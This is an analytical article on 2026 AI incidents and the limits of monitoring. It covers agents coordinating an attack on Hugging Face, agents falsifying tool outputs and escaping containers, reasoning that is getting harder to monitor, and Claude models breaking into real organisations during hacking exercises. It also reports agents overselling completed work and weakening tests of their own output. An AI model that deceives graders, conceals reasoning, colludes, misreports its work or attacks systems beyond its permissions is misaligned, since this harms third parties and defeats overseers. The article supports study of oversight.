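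The monitor's performance against the next group is harder to predict. OpenAI says hindsight helped it find this kind of behaviour in old records. If it used the same hindsight to adjust the live monitor, that monitor should do best on the July incident. Paging staff also doesn't stop an attack by itself, so the claim assumes that they would have paused a hacking test for showing signs of hacking, which they didn't do in June.

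### Can the agents change the record?

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it reviewed, in which agents had falsified the result of a tool call. Each showed a command followed by output that the command had not produced. All these cases were small tests of the technique and easy to spot. The agents' eventual goal was to fake a solution that would convince the scorer they imagined. METR found no agent that had altered earlier entries in its transcript, though it could not rule this out.

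OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

According to both accounts, agents tried to tamper with the evidence, said so openly in their reasoning, and were trying to fool an automated grader much more than any person. Neither account reports a successful large-scale cover-up. But METR says that false outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, which is hard to reconcile with the logs being unaffected.

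Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one METR received. METR guesses that a scorer that read transcripts would have used ones like those METR saw, which is some evidence against this explanation. Alternatively, OpenAI may mean that its logs accurately stored whatever the tools returned, even when that output was false. Or OpenAI may not have observed these small tests at all. The published accounts don't show which explanation is true.

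Some agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands. Even a log the agents could not alter would have recorded whatever that software reported, including any false results. Operators therefore have to protect the software that produces the results as well as the log that stores them.

The falsifications left traces because the transcript recorded the actions an agent took to set them up. The technique also didn't let the agent see any output that the transcript omitted. A monitor can therefore catch a falsification by comparing the agent's reasoning, its earlier actions and the suspicious result. But METR's first search, for deception, missed these cases. A later search for tampering found the 96 cases but missed several that investigators already knew about, so 96 is a minimum.

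The records also had gaps unrelated to deceit. When a container reset itself, it wiped recent activity from the transcript, and METR estimates that 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board was lost this way. Individual actions had no timestamps, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests on known times, these estimates were typically wrong by about 12 seconds, but one was wrong by nine hours. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted the store, but METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board by then.

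METR couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts by hand, so it relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers had run on. These monitors often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that a change an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code was malicious and falsely labelled. METR didn't notice the monitors lying, but it isn't confident that it would have detected lies. Because an AI monitor's summary is itself an agent's account of events, somebody has to check at least part of it against the record.

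### Reasoning that is getting harder to read

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card, the safety document published with a model, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how much incriminating information appears in the chain of thought, the signal that had been so useful in July, when the model misbehaves. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the card as saying that OpenAI measured this both when the model was left to itself and when it was given a reason to evade the monitor.

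OpenAI also measured how well models can change their own reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding a certain word. A model that can do this might also be able to leave incriminating information out of its reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent.

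In March, OpenAI presented its models' inability to control their own reasoning as good news. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3 per cent when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so this score can't be compared directly with Astra's 60.9 per cent. However, the three scores for reasoning of equal length show a steep rise.

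When OpenAI told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have had nothing to read in those cases, but one that also covered actions could still have inspected the tool calls.

Bensinger reports that Astra is more likely to conceal its reasoning intentionally. OpenAI says more narrowly that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, and that this finding rests largely on tests in which it instructed them to do so. It has seen no sign of steganography (reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text), so it thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning had often acknowledged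 the limits of the task when it went beyond its instructions in simulated hacking tests, which a monitor could still have used.

OpenAI says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings. The drop is encouraging if it reflects better behavior, but if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less there.

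Part of the cause may be the model's design. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had built Astra partly with a technique that makes a model more capable but hides some of its reasoning. A model built this way processes a query several times without writing out each step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused, but Infobae notes that he gave no details. Fortune (2026) found that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the method further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

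Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* reports that three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, have called for work on chain-of-thought monitoring to continue. OpenAI says that it also wants the work to continue, and that it dismissed them for sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation, not for raising concerns.

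GPT-6.2 Astra seems to continue the trend. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust. Thezvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose its value soon where it matters most, but grants that monitors which see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

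According to the Russian edition of *Inc.*, a later OpenAI study compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Control may therefore be a poorer guide to the danger than the jump to 60.9 per cent suggests. The researchers attribute the loss of transparency partly to growing ability and partly to design, training methods and the wish to save computing power. Earlier OpenAI work had found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which raises costs for a company that serves millions of requests.

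## What does a clean monitoring result prove?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

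Those numbers show how hard it would be for a monitor to catch such cases as they happen, so we have to ask what it means when a monitor finds nothing.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of real cases (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless runs (its false-positive rate). Both figures are generous assumptions. If 3 of the 141,006 runs are real cases, the monitor will almost certainly catch all three. It will also flag about 141 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 48 will be real.

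The general formula uses the base rate b (how common the behaviour is among all runs), the recall r and the false-positive rate f:

share of alarms that are real = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, because four runs attacked the same company. A monitor flags runs rather than incidents, so six is the fairer count. By that count, about one alarm in 25 is real, which is still a poor ratio.

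Better recall would barely help, since the monitor already catches nearly everything. The false alarms come from the huge number of harmless runs. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 24,000 harmless runs.

A second reader can help by rechecking the 147 alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first reader and its mistakes are unrelated, this would leave the six real cases and probably no false ones. But the mistakes are likely to be related, because a legitimate hacking exercise that looks like an attack to one reader will often look like one to the next. Rechecking also takes time, and people who find that 24 of every 25 alarms are false may come to assume the next one is false too.

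### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in a much smaller test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), in which AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. AISI used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems, but deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

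AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. At that base rate, the imaginary monitor would catch about ten real cases and probably raise no false alarms. A monitor that is nearly useless in one setting can therefore be excellent in another.

With so few runs, AISI was also able to review the full set by combining automated scans of the transcripts with manual analysis by experts. But no monitor built for the test had raised the alarm when the agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, on 28 July.

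AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but AISI counted any action beyond the limits of the test, while Anthropic counted break-ins. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to exceed those limits to solve the task. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 therefore can't be assumed to hold for the same models in ordinary use.

The rate also varied by model. Five of the seven models had 44 runs between them and no unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs, and both of its unsanctioned actions came in a single run. The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must therefore have been Mythos 5's, or 21 per cent of its 43 runs.

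### What "nothing found" rules out

Those five models may be no safer than Mythos 5, despite their clean results. If AISI divided their runs evenly, each had about nine. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten has a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of getting through nine runs without misbehaving.

More generally, if a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. One can then ask how large p could be before a clean result became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5 per cent:

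(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If all n runs are clean, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate of bad runs is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After a thousand clean runs, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small. For nine runs it gives 33 per cent, while the exact limit is 28 per cent.

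That limit is above Mythos 5's 21 per cent, so AISI's test can't show that any one of the five models behaves better than Mythos 5. Pooling their 44 clean runs lowers the limit to about 7 per cent, which is decent evidence that the five behave better as a group, provided the runs were independent.

The rule holds only if the monitor catches every case of misbehaviour. If it doesn't, the limit becomes 3/(n × recall). Suppose the software company runs its coding agents 3,000 times without an alarm. With perfect recall, the limit is 0.1 per cent. If the monitor catches only one in ten of the agents that try to look harmless, the limit for that kind of misbehaviour is 1 per cent. Even a low limit can allow a lot of harm if the company runs its agents often enough. Over a million further runs, a limit of 0.1 per cent would allow 1,000 cases of misbehaviour.

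So the company needs to know its monitor's recall, which is hard to measure because real cases are scarce. In September, Anthropic reported how its monitors would have handled the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two. The filters' result is encouraging, but a filter with a recall of only 37 per cent would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

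Anthropic also tested new monitors that read an agent's chain of thought after a run. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. This is worse than an occasional random miss because a monitor that accepts a false argument once will probably accept it again. Its recall could be high on average but close to zero for agents that argue the same way. The formula can't show this because it uses a single figure for recall.

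### When agents do not act independently

The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent, but AISI's were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one agent's sustained activity. The ten runs therefore provide fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence about how often such behaviour starts.

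Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of agents, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation in misbehaviour between members of a group. If ρ is 0, agents in a group misbehave independently. If ρ is 1, either the whole group misbehaves or none of it does.

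The table applies this to 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the July message board, assuming that a perfect monitor watched them all and found nothing.

| Arrangement | ρ | Effective sample | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 separate agents | 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 400 groups of three | 0.5 | 600 | 0.5% |
| One group of 1,200 | 0.01 | 92 | 3.2% |
| One group of 1,200 | 0.5 | 2 | 78% |

The values of ρ are invented, and the formula was designed for averages rather than for upper limits on rare events, so the last column is only a rough guide. But at a correlation of 0.5, watching 1,200 connected agents gives about as much evidence as watching two unconnected ones. Adding agents to the group doesn't help, because the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ.

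According to METR's account of the July records, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the Hugging Face attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on the company's server. The share then climbed rapidly to over 90 per cent. Without that discovery, hundreds of agents might have stayed out of the attack, and an observer could have counted each of them as a separate sign of good behaviour, even though whether they joined depended on the same event.

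Nobody can work out ρ from July alone, since one board is only one group. The value of ρ is unlikely to be zero even among agents with no contact, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices, as they did when 18 of 30 agents picked the same branch name. Good sandboxes can remove the part of the correlation that comes from communication, but not the part due to the shared model.

An operator could get a tighter limit by testing many small groups, as in the table's second row, but clean results from groups of three are little evidence of what 1,200 agents would do together. For large groups, the sample size is the number of groups tested, not the number of agents. Bringing the limit down to 5 per cent would take about 60 clean trials of the whole group, or 72,000 agents in total.

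Dependence does help investigators in one way, because a single discovery can lead them to everyone else involved. Once OpenAI knew where the July board was, it could search its records for the board's name, and that simple text search produced 1,196 of the transcripts METR studied.

### What Anthropic's searches missed

Anthropic counted three incidents in its July review but missed a fourth, because the AI agents it used to search for relevant runs overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling records for METR. The overlooked set contained the fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

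Missing transcripts are a different problem from low recall. A monitor can't catch a case in a transcript it never receives, and dividing the number of detected cases by recall doesn't correct for missing records. Readers of a clean result therefore need to know how the searchers chose what to search.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

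The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gets the order of events wrong. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the larger scan, so the scan's value lies in what it did not find. Finding all four known cases is a modest test of the scan's recall, which could still be as low as 47 per cent. If there were four further incidents, a scan with that recall would have about an 8 per cent chance of missing them all. The test may also overstate the scan's recall, because the people who designed the scan knew what the four known incidents looked like.

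The scan's method limits its conclusion too. Agents that exchanged notes through an internal package store, without touching the internet, might never have made it into the 9.2 million. So the result is good evidence that Anthropic had few other break-ins of this kind, but much weaker evidence that its agents had not been coordinating. (Anthropic says that each of the four incidents involved agents working alone.)

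The words "similar or worse severity" also did not rule out milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published one month later on 9 October, describes four more kinds of unintended behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers them much less serious than the break-ins and says those it has identified so far had minimal impact.

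One case shows how long such behaviour can go unnoticed. On 18 July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic did not tell the police until the week of 9 October. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that the company discovered various incidents of this kind in late September. If the tip was among them, Anthropic took about ten weeks to find it and up to two more to report it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

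The break-ins had gone unnoticed for longer. The earliest of the three that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, and the January incident took about seven months to surface. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything, so the absence of complaints is not evidence that no harm occurred.

The first three incidents, at least, went undetected because nobody had looked for them. How hard they were to find had little to do with the delay, since Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. AISI detected its agents' activity three days after it began because an alert on network traffic was already running.

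The Next Web points out that legal duties to report incidents begin when a company knows about them, and that Anthropic's account shows how many resources it takes to discover them. A company that searches less will have less to report, so its record may look cleaner than Anthropic's to outsiders.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

No company could have people read 481 million transcripts. Even METR's set of about 1,300 was too large for the investigators to read in their six days at OpenAI. Many of those transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 English words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and more than 30 working years for the whole set.

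The investigators spent about $400,000 in free credits having GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attackers' models, do most of the reading. Agents running this model searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

The analysts made some basic errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked an agent to look for anything interesting in the transcripts, and many of its claims did not hold up.

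Other results show how much an AI analyst can miss. To estimate how complete its early set of about 285 transcripts was, METR had an analyst look for the agents that wrote 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. The analyst found three, but OpenAI found six when it searched more thoroughly for the same 15. METR's estimate of completeness had been too low because the analyst missed some of the agents.

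Results also depended on how the analyst interpreted its instructions. In METR's final search, at least 20 per cent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches found around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, so neither figure is wrong.

The analysts' bias is more worrying than their carelessness. METR fears that Sol's bias toward the agent it was reading about made the agents' reasoning look too innocent, and thinks Sol may also have made their activities look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. When METR had a second analyst review the falsely labelled change to Hugging Face's code, the reviewer suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because the agent had approval, which came from other agents on the message board.

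METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and METR thought that reading about such cooperation might make it more likely to collude again. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident that they would have, so this is another clean result from a monitor with unknown recall.

More copies of the same analyst would not solve this, because they would share its blind spots. The formula for groups of agents also applies to groups of monitors. If the errors of five copies have a correlation of 0.8, the five are equivalent to about 1.2 independent readers. A different model should add more, especially one that had no part in the incident. An operator can also plant transcripts of known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many the analyst catches. This would at least measure the analyst's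 recall for the kinds of misbehaviour the operator thought to plant.

METR used Sol anyway because it did not have time to do a similar investigation otherwise. Better prompts reduced some of the problems, but METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. METR is also less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

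## How far should an agent's account of itself be believed?

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for accounts of what other agents had done. Investigators who ask an agent about its own actions also rely on a model's account, but in this case the model is the one under investigation.

Suppose the software company's library agent has changed the billing records. Its account of what it did may include four things: a status report, such as "all tests pass, nothing else changed"; the reasoning it wrote in its transcript before it acted; an answer to a direct question, such as whether it worked with the billing agent; and a claim about its inner states or intentions, such as that it believed the records were a test copy. Anyone with access can check the status report against the files in a few minutes, but they can't check the claimed belief that way.

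### How a report can be false without deceit

To deceive someone, an agent must have the truth available and say something else in order to mislead. Many false reports have duller causes.

Developers train models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, and people like good news. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found that human judges sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one that didn't. Such judgements can teach a model to report success even if nobody intended that.

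A model may also be unable to report accurately how it did something. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model for its method, it instead described adding the ones and carrying the 1. People learn to add that way at school, and the texts the model was trained on presumably explain addition the same way.

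Role-play can also lead an agent to give a false account of itself. In one of its hacking exercises, Anthropic had Claude play an employee of a made-up company. A false answer given in character doesn't mislead anyone who knows about the role-play, but a later reader of the transcript may not be able to tell which statements were made in character.

Agents also read text written by others, and they can lose track of who wrote what. Shapira and colleagues asked two of their agents, Ash and Flux, to compare notes in a chat room. Flux received its own messages back, tagged with its user ID, and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't step in, and Flux took about six minutes to recover. Anyone who had believed Flux would have wrongly reported that two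 copies of it were in contact.

Agents also deceive deliberately, as the July agents did when they spent days planning how to disguise the source of their flags. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including cases of made-up results and attempts to cover tracks.

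### "The task is done"

Ash, the agent that reset its email to protect a secret, told the researcher who had shared it that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there, because the reset had wiped only the local setup. The next day Ash posted about the episode on Moltbook and declared that "Nuclear options work".

Shapira and colleagues describe other status reports that left out important information. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file, it started two background programs on the owner's server and announced that the setup was complete. This was accurate, but it left out that the programs had no stopping condition and would run until somebody noticed them. Another agent, Jarvis, listed six emails when someone asked for everything from the past 12 hours. When the same person told it to check again,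 it found 18.

The researchers were trying to break these agents, so the cases provide little evidence about ordinary work. A different team examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The team counted a session as overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supported. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each verdict of severe overselling. The team reviewed samples by hand and adjusted the criteria.

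They found severe overselling in about 1.8 per cent of sessions. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would receive about 18 seriously misleading reports daily. They also found a severe case of an agent weakening a test or review of its own work in about 1.9 per cent of sessions.

In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature and record the answers for other agents to follow. Its tool for asking questions was broken and returned a blank answer all sixteen times. The agent wrote down specific choices anyway, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user exposed this by asking why nobody had asked them anything.

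A case could count as "severe" without proof that the agent knew its report was false. The criteria excused an agent that misread a real test result but not one that invented a result. The judge had trouble catching omissions because it had to search the whole transcript for something that wasn't there, so the true rate of misleading omissions is probably higher. The figure for weakened reviews is less reliable because one user's sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases.

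### Does stated reasoning mention what changed the answer?

An experimenter can test stated reasoning by adding something to the prompt that changes the model's answer and then checking whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and argued for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent.

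Those models did not write the long chains of thought that current ones do. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested two that did. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted shortcut to a high score. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time, but on five of the six kinds of task they mentioned it in under 2 per cent of cases.

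An omission of this kind isn't necessarily concealment. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right hadn't noticed the effect of position, so they weren't hiding it. The experiments also used questions that a model can answer with little written work. An agent that spends days breaking into a company has to keep track of its plans somewhere, which may be why the July agents wrote so much incriminating text. So although stated reasoning often leaves out a cause, an agent should find it harder to leave out its plan on a long task.

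The 2025 figures are for models that developers have since replaced. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) cites tests of the much newer Claude Mythos 5 as evidence that models still don't always write down everything they are thinking.

### Can a model observe its own states?

A model's claims about its inner states are hard to test because nobody knows what those states are. Jack Lindsey partly solved this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by inserting a known state into the model, a method called concept injection.

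He first recorded a Claude model's internal activity while it processed a particular word, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. When he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, the model reported something like shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

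Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in only about 20 per cent of trials, even with the best settings. But it never claimed to notice anything in 100 control trials with nothing injected. So in this experiment, the model's claim to notice a concept was good evidence that one had been injected, but its denial was almost no evidence that nothing had been.

In another experiment, Lindsey made the model's answer begin with a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it. The model's answer therefore did depend on its internal activity. But an agent that can sincerely claim an intention it never had is an unreliable source on its own motives.

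### Four break-ins during hacking exercises

Anthropic has since had to decide how far to believe its models' accounts after real harm. The four break-ins it found in its records all occurred in exercises from one outside partner, Irregular. In each exercise, Claude had to find a hidden flag on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it with access. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

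Claude Mythos 5 found credentials in its exercise that connected it to the real internet. It had also read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that didn't yet exist. It decided to publish malicious code under the package's name on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. Mythos 5 used most of the run's nearly 1,900 actions to get an account there. It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, and eventually found an email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

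PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine new packages. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that firm's live database.

Early on, Mythos 5 had written that the registry's defences seemed like the real internet and that, if so, publishing there would be a real attack and unacceptable. In its next piece of reasoning, it decided that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, it decided this because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, and because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging. When the scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters.

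An unnamed internal model lost its target when the exercise shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and tested at length whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and that nearby machines were other contestants' targets. It broke into one company's systems and installed a remote-control script. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

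After about 1,800 actions against its fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, though it made no claim about a simulation. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the exercise.

The fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, began when the model accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task with the command meant for that, but another configuration mistake had disabled the command. It tried to end the task seven more times, and between attempts it got into a third party's machine, took credentials and read one person's private information. It too described outside systems as part of the exercise, though about 1 per cent of its reasoning passages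 raised the possibility that they were unrelated.

### Why Anthropic first believed the models

Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, six days after identifying three of the incidents. It wrote that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a model not behaving as its developers want).

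There was a case for this. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details. The models repeatedly mentioned the simulation in their reasoning. Anthropic also wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which left little time for experiments. It was even somewhat optimistic because the internal model, its newest, had stopped on its own.

By 31 August, Anthropic had also identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems, in addition to the operational problem. On 9 September it published the full assessment and withdrew its claim about what Claude believed. It says it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

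### What the edited transcripts showed

If Mythos 5 published the package because it thought the internet was fake, evidence that the internet was real should have made it hesitate. Anthropic tested this by stopping the transcript at a chosen action, changing the evidence just before it, and letting the model continue from there many times.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the altered evidence raised the share of continuations in which it said that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. In one continuation it wrote that it was looking at the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

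Anthropic then inserted a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet. After that, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

These results fit recklessness better than an honest mistake or a simple lie. Mythos 5 did respond to the fact that a target was real, but only once that fact was beyond argument. Somebody who sees a serious chance of attacking a stranger's systems and carries on is reckless, whatever they think the exact odds are. The charge can therefore stand even if the 88 per cent figure counts mere hedges and the model still thought a simulation much more likely.

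To test whether Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the result of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged about 1 per cent that way. The comparison is a little unfair to the model because the fresh copies hadn't seen the instruction saying there was no internet access, which, if trusted, is a reason to doubt that the results were real. But the instruction can't explain why the model's judgements changed during the run.

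Anthropic traced the change by pausing the transcript at many points and asking Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. Throughout this period, the model had been collecting evidence that the internet was real.

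Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers and in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that no operator would see. When it conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56 per cent of the time and stopped or cut back its actions only 7 per cent of the time. In one case, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, but when challenged it called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

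It is less certain whether Mythos 5 knew that its surroundings were real. One of Anthropic's tools uses a model to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19 per cent) the tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. But the tool can invent things, and a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only restate what the model was visibly writing. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence and reports no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

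### Two models whose words were a better guide

The same method partly supported Opus 4.7's account of itself. Its stated reasoning was that the target was real but access was permitted. When Anthropic inserted further proof that the company was real, the model engaged with the company's systems about as often as before (67 per cent of continuations, compared with 69 per cent). A notice on the company's system saying that access was forbidden cut this to 23 per cent, nearly all of which was only reading. A note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on permission, as its stated reasoning implied, but it had hardly ever checked whether it had permission.

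The internal model's statements had a mixed record. Its decision to stop had impressed Anthropic in July, but when Anthropic let it continue from that moment many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases, which showed that the original decision had been lucky. However, when the model had a working command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

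The internal model answered no in 225 of 300 responses when asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. A promise about a hypothetical case does not constrain an agent if the agent can always deny that the case has arisen.

Both models were more forthcoming when questioned. The internal model at least partly admitted bias every time, and Opus 4.7 always conceded that it lacked permission once Anthropic asked who had granted it. These admissions, like denials, deserve some suspicion. The question to the internal model described how it favoured one kind of evidence before asking whether that was biased, and a model trained to please would be inclined to agree.

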